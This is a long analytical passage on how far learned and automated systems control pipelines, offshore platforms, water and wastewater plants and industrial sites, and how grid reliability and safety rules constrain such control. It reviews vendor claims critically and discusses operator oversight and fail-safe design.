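Suppose 1,000 m³ of oil enters a pipeline in an hour and 988 m³ leaves. The pressure has risen, so the software calculates that the pipe now holds 8 m³ more. The other 4 m³ could be a leak or a measurement error, because each meter could be wrong by 5 m³. If the company sets the alarm at 10 m³ to avoid false alarms, a real leak of 4 m³ an hour could lose 96 m³ in a day without triggering it. Averaging over several hours reveals smaller leaks but takes longer. Machine learning can help distinguish a leak from the pressure changes that follow a pump start. The software normally raises an alarm, and the controller decides how to respond.

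Controllers can get that decision badly wrong. When an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, the software gave a useful warning. Control-room staff had the authority to act on it, but they attributed the alarms to gaps in the oil column and restarted the pumps twice. They took more than 17 hours to recognise the rupture. US accident investigators calculated that 81% of the spilled oil escaped during the two restarts.

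This is an argument for valves that close without waiting for a person. An automatic shut-off valve closes when the local pressure falls far or fast enough, while a remote-control valve waits for a command. Since 2022, US rules have required one of these, or an equivalent, on most new or replaced pipelines at least six inches in diameter, and companies must close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The 30 minutes start only when someone identifies the rupture, so the limit wouldn't have helped much at Marshall.

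Closing a valve can also do damage. If it stops a moving liquid suddenly, the pressure rises by

Δp = ρcΔv

where ρ is the liquid's density, c is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in the liquid's speed. For oil of 850 kg/m³ moving at 2 metres a second, with a wave speed of 1,000 metres a second, the rise is 17 bar. That could burst a pipe already running near its limit. On a gas line the danger is different, since a false closure can cut off a town in winter. A learned system with permission to close valves would therefore need limits on how quickly it closed them and in what order, as well as on when.

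There is no well-documented case of a pipeline company letting a learned system start main pumps or close main valves on its own. The nearest example may be software from the Canadian company CruxOCM. The software issues the series of commands that a human controller would otherwise give to start a pipeline or change its flow, and the US company Phillips 66 has tested it. But it combines physical models and written rules with other methods, so it is better evidence that pipeline companies will automate a controller's commands than that they will trust a learned model to choose them.

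### A platform with no crew

Suppose an unmanned platform has eight wells, an operator on shore and a learned optimiser. The optimiser sets each well's choke, the valve that regulates its flow. It can keep each choke between 40% and 60% open, and move it by at most 2 percentage points every ten minutes. The operator can switch the optimiser off, and a separate safety system closes all the wells if the pressure in the platform's separator gets too high.

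In normal running, the optimiser controls the flow within its limits, and the operator can stop it or change those limits. This division of authority is the same without a crew on site, but nobody is there to hear an unusual noise and report it to the control room.

Suppose a compressor trips and gas backs up into the separator. If the operator has a few minutes before the pressure reaches the trip point, partly closing the chokes may prevent a full platform shutdown. But the optimiser might respond to falling production by opening them. Both would have authority over the same valves, and the operator might be too busy with alarms to notice the conflict. A simple solution is to have fixed logic switch off the optimiser whenever a compressor trips. If the pressure still reaches the trip point, the safety system overrides both the operator and the optimiser.

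If the link to shore fails, the consequences depend on where the optimiser runs. If it runs on shore, both it and the operator lose contact with the platform, and the chokes can hold their last positions. If it runs on the platform, it can keep operating, and nobody can switch it off. It could open every choke from 40% to 60% in ten moves over 90 minutes, all within its limits. Its permissions haven't changed, but it has more authority in practice because the operator can no longer veto its moves.

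Valemon's design avoids this by shutting down when it loses contact. That is the safest choice for a gas platform with nobody on board, but every false alarm about the link stops production and may require a helicopter trip. A compromise would be to freeze the optimiser after a minute without a signal from shore and shut the platform down if the loss lasts longer. The timer would have to be separate from the optimiser because, as Havtil's *AI on the fast track* explains, only a detector entirely independent of the software can be relied on to find an unsafe condition that the software has caused.

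## Automation in water and wastewater utilities

Water utilities run pumps and valves from control rooms, much as pipeline companies do, but most are far smaller, and their staff still make many routine decisions themselves. A few utilities let learned controllers make some of these decisions, mainly how much chemical to add to drinking water and how much air to blow through sewage.

### Fixed logic and manual work

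A typical drinking-water works takes water from a river and adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. It then filters out the clumps, disinfects the water and pumps it to storage tanks. A wastewater plant lets solids settle, then blows air through large basins where bacteria break down organic matter and ammonia. Fixed logic does most of the minute-by-minute work, using settings that people choose:

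| Task | Usual automatic control | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping | Level switches or timers start and stop pumps | The start and stop levels |
| Chemical dosing | A dosing pump follows the flow | The dose per litre |
| Pipe pressure | Valves hold a set pressure, sometimes lower at night | The pressure setting |
| Aeration | A PID loop adjusts the air to hold an oxygen target | The target, and corrections when the loop struggles |
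| Sewer gates | Fixed weirs, or gates that follow water levels | Gate positions in unusual storms |

A level switch turns a pump on and off according to the water level in the tank, regardless of the price of electricity. Lifting 100 litres a second by 50 metres takes about 70 kW at 70% efficiency. If the pump runs six hours a day, moving those hours from a rate of 20 cents per kWh to one of 8 cents saves about $50 a day. A timer can do this when demand is predictable. When it isn't, an optimiser with a demand forecast can help keep the tank from running low before the cheaper hours begin.

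Dosing logic has a similar limitation. At 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre and a flow of 100 litres a second, the dosing pump adds 3 grams a second. If the flow rises to 120 litres a second, the pump adds 3.6 grams. But if rain has made the river muddier, each litre needs more coagulant, and the pump doesn't adjust for that. Operators usually work out the new dose from laboratory tests. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) write in *GVFs in the Real World* that plants typically change the dosing rate no more than once a day.

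### A sector of small utilities

The United States has about 48,000 community water systems, meaning those that serve at least 25 residents or 15 connections year-round, according to EPA (2025). NAWC (2026), the trade body for private water companies, puts the number at 52,000, compared with 3,300 electric utilities, and says more than half of the water systems serve only a few hundred customers.

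Sewage treatment is also fragmented. EPA's *2022 Clean Watersheds Needs Survey* (2024) counted 17,544 publicly owned treatment works serving 270 million people. According to Kumar, of the University of Maryland's Environmental Finance Center, 12,867 of them serve fewer than 10,000 people each and about 25 million in total. That is 73% of the works and about 9% of the people served. EPA's *Community Water System Survey* found a similar pattern in drinking water, where most systems are small and private but most people depend on large public ones. Learned control could therefore reach most Americans even if nearly all utilities went without it.

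Small systems have little money or staff to spare. Circle of Blue's *Broke and on their own, small water systems lose ground* reports that some keep only paper records of their pipes, and that people who run the smallest may also oversee the fire department. In an industry survey that wasn't limited to small utilities, only 43% said they charged enough to cover the full cost of service. In testimony to Congress, Hill (2026) warned that up to half of the sector's operators could leave within ten years. Those departures would give utilities a reason to buy automation, but would also leave fewer people who can take over when it fails.

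### Aeration

At the Eastern Municipal Water District, which serves nearly a million people in southern California, aeration accounts for almost half of the treatment plants' electricity bills. Too little air leaves ammonia in the water, and too much wastes power. The district's PID loops controlled aeration poorly because the basins are large and respond slowly, so operators made adjustments by hand most days.

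Rockwell Automation's *EMWD Uses Technology to Meet Sustainability Goals* describes a one-plant trial of a model that predicts oxygen demand from flow and ammonia load. The software continually adjusts the response of the PID loop, which moves the air valves before the oxygen level drifts far. It runs on a controller inside the plant and makes changes without human approval, so it has control authority, although staff still choose the oxygen target.

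The district used its old control for one month and the learned version for the next, when air use fell by as much as 31%. District manager Matthew Melendrez estimated that steadier control would save 960 kWh a day and would also let staff lower the oxygen target, saving another 1,370 kWh a day. The combined savings would be worth about $102,000 a year, but more than half depends on staff lowering the target. The comparison is weak because temperature and sewage load change from month to month, and "as much as 31%" is presumably the best result, not the average. Still, the district kept the system running after the trial.

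Korean trials had similar results. In a trial at a wastewater plant, automatic operation cut blower energy use by about 37%, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Operators generally leave blowers on a high setting because they can't adjust them around the clock. As with steam use at ENEOS, much of the saving probably comes from replacing manual control rather than from machine learning in particular.

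These savings are smaller at smaller plants. The Californian plant treats 7 million gallons a day. The average small treatment works in Kumar's figures serves about 1,900 people, who might produce 0.19 million gallons a day. The same proportional saving at a works of that size would be under $3,000 a year, which would hardly pay for the installation.

### Recommendations that staff type in

Four other American plants use machine learning only for advice. *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin*, by Johnson, Yang and colleagues, describes ODIN, cloud-hosted software that combines learned forecasts with a conventional simulation of each plant. It recommends chemical doses at two plants, oxygen targets at another, and when to release stored sewage at a plant in Virginia. At the Durham plant in Oregon, staff choose which recommendations to accept and type them into SCADA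 at fixed times of day. The utility keeps ODIN disconnected from its controllers for cybersecurity reasons.

The Arizona pilot exposed an error that could have done more harm if the software had been running in closed loop. Two basins shared a pump that removed sludge, so the software assigned half of the pump's flow to the basin it was modelling. When operators took the other basin out of service, all of the flow came from the working basin, but the software still counted only half. As a result, it overestimated the solids in that basin for weeks in late 2023. A controller acting on that estimate might have removed too many of the bacteria that clean the water.

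The same simulation also showed that an ammonia probe was reading too high because staff had calibrated it with test kits that reacted to sulphides in the sewage. A second estimate of the same quantity is useful for checking a sensor even if the software never controls anything.

### Reinforcement learning in Drayton Valley

Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, has one of the few waterworks with a reinforcement-learning controller. Researchers at the University of Alberta first worked on prediction there, using a small pilot plant with 480 sensors that each report once a second. According to *ISL Adapt*, from Alberta's machine-learning institute, Amii, the pilot at first sent its treated water to the sewer so that experiments couldn't affect the town's supply.

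Janjua and colleagues trained software to predict a weighted sum of a sensor's future readings:

Gₜ = oₜ₊₁ + γoₜ₊₂ + γ²oₜ₊₃ + …

Here o is a reading, such as the pressure on a filter, and γ gives later readings less weight, as it does later rewards in the ENEOS algorithm. If γ is 0.99, a reading 100 seconds after the first counts about 37% as much. Software that kept learning from new readings predicted better than software trained only on old ones, because the river changes so much during the year. The water is clear under winter ice and muddy during the spring thaw.

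Software that keeps learning needs a suitable learning rate, which sets how strongly each new reading changes it. Testing different rates on a live plant would be slow and risky. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested them on sequences that models generated from old records. The best models looked up similar past moments and copied what happened next. These gave realistic filter pressures over 30,000 steps, whereas neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100. All the models did worse on other sensors.

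The software in both studies took no actions, so neither study is evidence of closed-loop control. That evidence comes from RL Core, a company the researchers founded, and its customers. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes software that writes dosing setpoints within limits that operators manage. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, adds that the software runs on servers at the site and changes how often the plant washes its filters. The software therefore has control authority over both dosing and filter-washing frequency.

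RL Core reports that chemical costs were 13% lower than with operators' dosing and that the average response time fell from 12 hours to one. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* calls the project a pilot and also reports a 15% reduction in the water wasted on washing filters. Neither account gives the length of the trial or explains how it allowed for river conditions, which matter because river water needs less coagulant in a clear autumn than during a spring thaw.

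The company's other figures are harder to interpret. RL Core claims a 47% cut in the use of chemicals that remove foul-smelling gas at a plant run by the utility EPCOR. But its *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports a cut of about 25% for the same kind of equipment at an unnamed plant. The two figures may come from different sites or measure different things.

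At its June 2026 product launch, RLCore (the company's newer spelling) said its software keeps learning on the live plant and needs no simulator. Continual learning suits changing river conditions, but it makes the software harder to test than the ENEOS controller, which seems to stay fixed between versions.

Utilities therefore have to rely more on the operators' limits but, as in the gas pipeline example, these can't rule out a poor value within the permitted range. A dose that is plenty in January might be far too little in April. Delayed effects are another difficulty. Janjua and colleagues note that a change in dose affects filter pressure within 30 minutes, while too much chemical can degrade the filter over the long run. Software that judged a dose by the next few hours would miss that damage.

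According to Amii's *From Research to Reality*, RL Core's software now runs in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia.

Learned pump control has less field evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) tested its method on two model networks. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) proposes training the software on a model built from SCADA records before it controls real pumps, much as engineers trained the ENEOS controller on a simulator.

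### Sewer gates in South Bend

Software in South Bend, Indiana, controls far more water, but there is little sign that it learns. The city has combined sewers, which carry rain and sewage in the same pipes and spill into the river when storms fill them. According to the International Water Association (IWA), a network of sensors and small programs has operated 13 gates and valves across the city since 2012. Operators can override it at any time but don't have to approve each move.

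EPA compares the method to a commodities market in which parts of the sewer trade spare capacity. For example, a main sewer might have room for another 500 litres a second when one branch is 90% full and another is 30% full. The software gives that capacity to the fuller branch and partly closes the gate on the other, which stores water until the storm passes. *Real Time Savings* (2012) describes the steps as measuring conditions, calculating the best use of storage and adjusting valves and pumps, none of which requires machine learning.

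Overflows fell by more than 70%, or roughly a billion gallons a year, and Xylem's *South Bend, Indiana reduces combined sewer overflow 80 percent* gives a higher, later figure. Rainfall and other work on the sewers could account for part of the change. The financial savings come mostly from construction the city avoided. After years of negotiation, regulators accepted a plan costing $276 million instead of $713 million, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Smart sewer technology leads to nearly $450 million in savings*. EPA puts the avoided spending at $500 million and Xylem at $400 million. All these savings estimates depend on how much the city would have built under the original plan.

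### One owner with 43 plants

Large utilities can roll out a system like this much faster. Singapore has a single national water agency, and nine companies treat nearly all of England's sewage. South Korea is the most useful comparison for learned control because its state company, K-water, has introduced it at 43 large water works, according to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025).

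K-water's models set inlet valves, chemical doses, mixer speeds and filter schedules. They run every one to five minutes, whereas operators took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. To choose a coagulant dose, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as very muddy or rich in algae, and applies a model made for that type. Officials who visited the first of these plants, at Hwaseong, in October 2024 reported minimal human involvement in dosing, though the plant still had 25 employees (Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025)).

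Estimates of the chemical savings vary widely. Shin gives 4% for the first trial at Hwaseong, Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* gives 14%, and Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* cites a World Economic Forum figure of 19%. These figures may cover different periods or plants, but another utility couldn't safely base its plans on any of them.

The pilot and expansion cost about $35 million and save $6.65 million a year, so they would pay for themselves in just over five years, ignoring running costs. Nearly half of the saving comes from cheaper equipment inspections, which don't depend on letting software control the treatment. The cost is about $800,000 per plant, more than most small American systems could justify. K-water could also develop the models once and reuse them, but a mistake in a shared model could reach all 43 plants.

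### How many utilities use AI

Surveys show roughly how common AI is in the sector, but not how often it controls equipment. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) surveyed 2,171 professionals in September and October 2025, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA’s State of the Water Industry report*. AWWA reports that 56% expected some benefit from generative AI and that 49% had no policy governing AI use. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

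Use of AI tools is also weak evidence of AI control. At DC Water, which serves Washington, nearly 70% of employees use them, mainly for administrative work, according to AWWA's *An AI series* (2026). In a survey of 100 professionals, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) found almost no use of AI in managing assets such as pipes and pumps.

Worldwide figures mostly come through suppliers. Xylem, which sells AI software, estimated in 2025 that about 15% of large utilities used AI and predicted 30% by 2026, according to Creamer Media's *Does water management need artificial intelligence?*. Xylem's *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI* reports that the research firm Bluefield documented 107 AI projects led by utilities in 2025. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, from 2023, has a better sample of 49 large American utilities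 chosen at random. Twelve had used AI, but only in experimental, manual or partial forms. Because the sample was small, the true share could have been from about 15% to 38%.

### Fragmentation and shared suppliers

Fragmentation slows the spread of learned control because each utility has to find its own money, data and staff. Data is often the easiest of these to get. In a survey by the engineering firm Black & Veatch (2026), 70% of respondents said they collected enough data, but many utilities lacked the people and systems to use it well. Olson (2026) warned Congress of a two-tier system in which large utilities modernise and small ones can't. Small towns can take part, as Drayton Valley did, although it had a university research group working at its plant.

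Separate utilities also limit the damage from a failure. A grid disturbance can spread across several states, but a bad chemical dose normally affects only the customers of one water system. If 48,000 systems chose their software independently, one faulty update would reach very few of them.

That protection is weaker if the utilities buy the same products. In 2023, intruders reached several separately owned American water utilities through one brand of controller. Small utilities are also poorly equipped to defend themselves. In the AWWA survey, nearly a quarter of them said they had little or no ability to carry out cybersecurity measures, according to Smart Cities Dive. A utility without IT staff has a reason to let a supplier host and maintain its software.

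There is little evidence that learned control is concentrating in a few companies. Eastern Municipal chose Rockwell partly because it already used Rockwell's controllers, and Xylem bought EmNet, the start-up behind South Bend's system. These two cases suggest that large suppliers have an advantage, but they don't measure market share. K-water, by contrast, hired a group of smaller Korean companies.

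There is even less evidence of a shift to hosted control. The software at Eastern Municipal and Drayton Valley changes settings from inside the plant, while cloud-hosted ODIN only advises. But Eastern Municipal is a large utility and Drayton Valley had expert help, so a village with one part-time operator might choose differently. Bluefield's count of 107 projects is inconclusive because they could come from 100 suppliers or from five. New York's audit of AI use covers water utilities and could provide better evidence if the state asked which supplier's software can change settings at each plant and where that software runs.

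## Vendor claims of autonomous operation

Most public information about AI in control systems comes from the companies that sell it. Their announcements often include enough detail to judge the claim, but the headline may overstate what the text describes. NERC interviewed people in the power industry for its 2024 white paper and found that some marketing material overstated the use of machine learning. Some users also didn't know which of their tools contained machine learning, so customers can unknowingly repeat a vendor's exaggeration.

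### Words with more than one meaning

Five terms cause most of the confusion:

| Term | What a reader may assume | What it sometimes describes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Software makes the decisions | People run the site from somewhere else |
| AI-powered | The software learned from data | Fixed rules or simple statistics |
| Agent | The software acts on equipment | The software writes reports or answers questions |
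| Closed loop | The software controls the plant | A trial on one unit |
| Deployed | The software is in control | The software is installed but only gives advice |

According to Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch*, the industry used the word "unmanned" for similar ambitions around 2012. That word was clearer because it only meant that nobody was on site.

GE Vernova (2026), which makes power equipment and grid software, uses the term "Autonomous Distribution" for technology that finds and isolates faults on local lines and restores power in seconds. Fixed switching logic can do much of this without machine learning. GE Vernova's version may do more, since the company also mentions predictive controls, but it was announcing a white paper and named no utility that uses the technology.

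"Agent" is at least as vague. California ISO's agents prepare evidence for human reviewers, while Siemens' agent edits engineering projects. Even "closed loop" can refer to a staff workflow rather than automatic control of equipment. Digital Refining's *Honeywell unveils innovative AI assistant for industrial operators* describes software that supports "closed-loop collaboration workflows", which apparently means that staff open a case for a problem and track it until someone resolves it.

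The verb in a vendor's claim can also show whether it describes a current capability or a possible one. A sponsored article on Utility Dive has a section headed "AI as the grid's new operator", but the text below it says only that AI "could close the loop" by acting on its own.

### Evidence that would settle a claim

Six pieces of information would settle most claims:

1. **The tag or register that the software writes to.** A tag is the name of a single point in a control system, such as a flow setpoint or a valve position. If the software writes only to a dashboard, it has no control authority.
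2. **The share of hours in automatic mode.** This should cover all the hours when the equipment was running, including start-ups and upsets.
3. **The number of operator interventions.** If operators switch a controller off 50 times a month for ten minutes each, it still runs for almost 99% of the time. But those 50 occasions may be all the difficult ones.
4. **The limits on its commands.** These include the permitted range, the rate of change and what takes over if the software fails.
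5. **The baseline for any saving.** The best comparison switches the software on and off on the same equipment under similar conditions.
6. **Confirmation from the owner.** An account from plant staff that includes failures is worth more than an executive's quote in the supplier's press release.

Many control systems already log setpoint changes and switches between manual and automatic, so the owner could usually work out the second and third items without a new study.

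The number of loops also matters. Suppose a plant has 400 control loops, and a learned controller runs three of them in automatic mode for 90% of the year. The supplier could truthfully report 90% automatic operation, even though the controller covers only about 0.7% of the site's loop-hours (3 × 0.9 ÷ 400).

That figure can also understate the controller's influence. If one of the three loops sets the feed rate for the whole plant, and the plant makes $1 million of product a day, a 1% change in feed is worth about $10,000 a day. The other 397 loops might mostly respond to what those three do. A good description of the controller would therefore say which loops it runs as well as how many.

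### Promises and advice

ABB, the Swiss-Swedish automation company, is supplying equipment to a chemical plant in Fujian, China, that is planned to produce 500,000 tons a year. According to *ABB Ethernet-APL Technology to Support Future Autonomous Operations at Chinese Chemical Facility* (2026), the design allows for "more autonomous operations in the future". The equipment includes a distributed control system, a safety instrumented system, gas detection and a training simulator (Chemical Online, 2026). None of these needs machine learning. The project also includes a plant data platform, which could later support learned models.

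The plant's owner is similarly cautious and expects "more autonomous ways of working over time". ABB promises so little that its claim is probably true. But neither company has said which decisions software will take over, or when.

ABB's *Solving today's operational challenges with autonomous-ready solutions* covers decision-support tools, which recommend actions to operators, and advanced process control, which sends commands to equipment. Plants have used advanced process control for decades. ABB also has a newer programme for adding digital functions "without touching mission-critical operations". As with the refinery optimiser, that separation wouldn't stop the new software from sending a bad setpoint if it had write permission.

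Emerson keeps its AI Agents outside the control loop and writes that they support "structured, context-aware actions" under human oversight. It is unclear from this description whether an agent can carry out an action once an operator accepts it, or whether the operator must do it by hand.

At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, the owner, TotalEnergies, has provided better evidence than the supplier, the American automation company Honeywell. Honeywell (2025) said in a headline that their pilot would "accelerate shift to industrial autonomy", but in the subheading it described a tool that helps operators make faster and better-informed decisions. Thomas Klein, a control engineer at the refinery, gave a detailed account at a Honeywell conference in June 2026 that fits the subheading.

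The pilot covers a coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products. A dip in steam pressure can trip a compressor, which may shut down the unit and force the refinery to burn off gas. According to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), one model predicts these dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators have acted on at least two of its alerts. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports earlier results, in which the system forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. Neither article gives the number of false alerts or missed events, so it's hard to know how far operators should trust a warning.

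TotalEnergies dropped another model, which predicted the level in the coker's drums with 75% accuracy, because the decision to switch drums also depended on conditions that the model didn't cover. A model that predicted when the heater tubes needed cleaning was about equally accurate, but Klein considered it promising.

The refinery also deployed an alarm-guidance tool on more than 300 tags. The tool only explains alarms and suggests responses based on past events, and it is still under evaluation. Nothing in Klein's account indicates that any of the software at Port Arthur has control authority.

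### A proof of concept in Abu Dhabi

Honeywell's boldest current claim concerns a petrochemical complex at Ruwais, in Abu Dhabi. Bailey's *Borouge and Honeywell join forces to demonstrate AI-powered autonomous operations* reported that Borouge, the plant's owner, originally planned to run a proof of concept, and that its partnership with Honeywell would eventually deliver the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale operation.

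By January 2026 the headline had become *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), but the text said only that the proof of concept was complete and was progress "toward" an autonomous control room. In June, Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Cognition, a product it said "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The same announcement still called the work at Ruwais a proof of concept, and said Borouge would further demonstrate the technology's potential before deciding how widely to use it.

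The test took place in a working plant, and Honeywell says the product makes automated decisions as well as recommendations, so the product may have had real control authority for a time. But the companies haven't said which loops it controlled, how many hours it ran or how often operators intervened. Borouge's endorsement is some evidence for the claim, but it doesn't supply these details. Honeywell's footnote for "industry-first" cites only Borouge's own announcement.

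The reported benefits, including up to 20% higher efficiency and up to 15% lower operating costs, are also estimates of potential. These figures appear in a list of sources that Honeywell published to support a video about another product, AutonomyX. The list covers five customer projects, and Ruwais is the only one where AI might have acted on the process itself. Two of the others are for monitoring equipment and predicting maintenance, one is a collaboration with Chevron that includes alarm management, and one is the Port Arthur pilot. Honeywell describes the benefits of AutonomyX as "anticipated", which is fair on this evidence.

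(The list describes its examples as customer experiences from 2024 to 2026, though one of the announcements dates from 2019.)

### A 20-kilowatt electrolyser

Schneider Electric, the French energy-technology company, worked with Microsoft and the Indian firm h2e POWER on what it calls India's first fully autonomous solid oxide electrolyser, which makes hydrogen by splitting steam at high temperature. Hydrocarbon Processing's *With Schneider Electric and Microsoft, h2e POWER deploys India's first fully autonomous* (2026) gives its size as 20 kW. The electrolyser has run stably for more than 6,000 hours, or 250 days.

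That is a decent test of the equipment, but "stable" doesn't rule out human intervention. The AI's role is also unclear. CRN Asia's *Schneider Electric, Microsoft deploy AI-driven control systems for green hydrogen operations* describes an assistant that writes control logic and configures systems, which is engineering work. Industrial Automation India reports that AI also controls the machine's heat balance in real time. If so, the AI has control authority over an important part of the process. A list of the settings it writes to would show what it controls.

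The companies report "promise" in cutting electricity use by up to 10%. Electricity makes up a little over 70% of the cost of hydrogen, so a full 10% cut would lower the total cost by about 7%. A 10 MW commercial plant would be 500 times larger than this machine and might not save as much.

Schneider's own presentation to customers, *Schneider Electric Autonomous Operations Innovations* (Noble and Kar, 2025), is more careful. It distinguishes a closed-loop controller from two open-loop advisers, one for a single process unit and one for several. The controller is meant for small equipment or a small group of controls, and uses reinforcement learning trained on 10,000 simulated scenarios. The presentation describes most customers as "not yet ready" for autonomous operations and other advanced capabilities. Training may reveal ways to halve response times in some cases, according to the presentation,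 but that result comes from simulation.

### Neural networks on gas turbines

GE Vernova has a much stronger claim with its Autonomous Tuning software, which adjusts aeroderivative gas turbines. These turbines are based on jet engines and can start quickly when the grid needs power. They need the right flame temperature and division of fuel within the combustor. An expert traditionally tunes them by hand each season, but the settings become less suitable as the weather or the fuel changes.

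GE Vernova's webinar *Reduce Acoustics, Emissions, and Fuel Spend with Automated Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Tuning* describes software that collects data from a turbine and, once conditions have varied enough, rebuilds its neural-network model without human involvement. It then uses the new model to send adjustments to the turbine's control system every two seconds, or up to 43,200 times a day, without human approval. The software therefore has control authority, even though it never connects directly to the turbine.

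GE Vernova also describes a sensible test at one site, where engineers ran the turbine with the software on and off under matching conditions. Emissions were much lower with the software on than with a fresh manual tuning, which is a tougher baseline than settings that have drifted for months. The customer had used the software for five years and had never had to stop it. Another customer went 12 months without a trip caused by combustion vibrations, after having them frequently.

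The missing details are the customers' names, the exact limits on each adjustment and the hours in automatic mode. GE Vernova argues that the software can't harm the turbine because the control system enforces its own safety limits. But a poor setting within those limits could waste fuel or raise emissions. The five-year record is also harder to interpret because, with automatic rebuilding, it covers a series of different models.

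### Confidential data and unreported control

Suppliers can reply that their customers keep operating data confidential. During the GE Vernova webinar, someone asked for the internal design and validation reviews, and the presenter wasn't sure they could be shared. There are good reasons for confidentiality, since production rates can reveal a company's costs to competitors and a list of tags and limits could help an intruder.

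But a company could publish the share of hours in automatic mode and the number of interventions without revealing either. If that is still too sensitive, an independent engineer could inspect the logs and publish a short summary. Klein discussed a model that TotalEnergies dropped, which shows that owners can be fairly open when they want to be. Confidentiality is a fair reason not to call an unsupported claim false, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

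Confidentiality can also hide real closed-loop control. The public knows about ENEOS and Fadhili largely because their owners let Yokogawa publicise them. A company that gains an advantage from a learned controller may prefer to keep it secret, and one that has used the same controller for 20 years may not think it worth announcing.

Coal power is probably the best example. GE Vernova says it has used neural networks to optimise coal combustion for more than 25 years, at over 200 installations worldwide. Some have probably closed, and others may only have advised operators. But if even a quarter ran in closed loop, that would be about 50 power plants, far more than the number of learned controllers in recent announcements.

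A search for AI could easily miss many of these systems. GE's product page *Achieve business outcomes that matter* describes the gas-turbine software as "AI-powered", but its entry for BoilerOpt, which adjusts the mix of air and fuel in boilers "in a closed-loop system", doesn't mention AI. A count of AI projects based on headlines could therefore include the plant in Fujian, where no one has announced a learned controller, and leave out a boiler that a neural network has been adjusting for years.

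## Reliability, safety and AI rules that limit machine control

A company that wants a learned model to control equipment directly may have to satisfy a grid regulator, a safety assessor and, in Europe, the AI Act. None of the rules covered here bans the practice outright. They make some uses expensive and barely regulate others, and the difference doesn't always reflect how much harm a model could do.

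| Rules | What they forbid | What they make costly | What they leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC operating standards | Running a major control room without certified operators | Automatic schemes that reconfigure the grid | Automatic generation control |
| NERC CIP (cybersecurity) | Nothing specific to AI | Frequent software changes at large sites | Next-day advice, local distribution |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 (functional safety) | Nothing outright | Learned components in safety systems | Most learned control of normal operation |
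| EU AI Act | Nothing specific to infrastructure | Safety components in energy and water supply, from December 2027 | Most process control |
| CISA's 2025 guidance | Nothing | Nothing directly | Everything, since it is voluntary |

### What grid operators must do themselves

More than 1,800 organisations must follow NERC's standards, according to its 2024 submission to the US Department of Energy, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*. In the United States, the standards take effect once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. Violations can bring penalties of more than $1.5 million a day, though most are far smaller.

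NERC standard PER-003 requires the companies that run the transmission network to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting directly or issuing instructions. Recipients must obey these instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, damage equipment or break another rule. NERC defines the instructions as commands from operating personnel, so a power station would have no duty under TOP-001 to obey one that an AI model issued on its own.

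A grid company therefore can't replace its certified operators with a model. But the standards don't require an operator to approve every command. Automatic generation control already adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, and the operators remain responsible for the result. A version that uses a machine-learning model could presumably work under the same arrangement.

Automatic switching is subject to stricter review. NERC defines remedial action schemes, such as the one on the Pacific AC Intertie, as systems that detect predetermined conditions and respond by cutting generation, disconnecting customers or reconfiguring the network. Under PRC-012, the regional reliability coordinator must review a new scheme before it enters service, and planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years. The definition excludes automatic generation control and schemes that switch capacitors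 remotely to regulate voltage. A learned voltage controller would therefore probably be exempt from the review, but a model that opened lines to relieve overloads probably wouldn't. Reviewers would want to know exactly which conditions trigger each action, which a neural network's developers would struggle to specify.

Another standard, TOP-010, requires control rooms to have a monitor that warns operators when the alarm processor fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, leaving its operators unaware of problems on the grid. This monitor would probably detect an AI alarm filter that crashed, but not one that kept running and hid an alarm operators needed.

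### Which computers CIP covers

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards sort control systems by how badly their loss could affect the bulk power system. The high-impact category covers the largest control centres. The medium-impact category includes substations at 500 kilovolts or more, and control systems that could affect at least 1,500 MW of generation at one plant. Everything else on the bulk power system is low impact.

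These rules apply only to a computer that counts as a cyber asset, meaning that its failure, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes of the moment it was needed. The computer still counts if the company has a backup.

For high- and medium-impact systems, the company must then check the background of anyone with access, train them, and control who can connect. It must record which software each machine runs, authorise each change, and verify afterwards that the change hasn't weakened security. High-impact systems also need testing before most changes go live. A supply-chain plan must cover topics such as how vendors will disclose security flaws. Low-impact sites have far fewer duties, although FERC (2026) approved new baseline controls for them in March to guard against coordinated attacks on many small sites.

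The consultant Tom Alrich writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that the CIP standards contain nothing for or against AI, since NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI mattered. He is right about the text, but the standards can still put AI at a disadvantage in practice, because a model that changes often will cost more to keep compliant than a fixed program.

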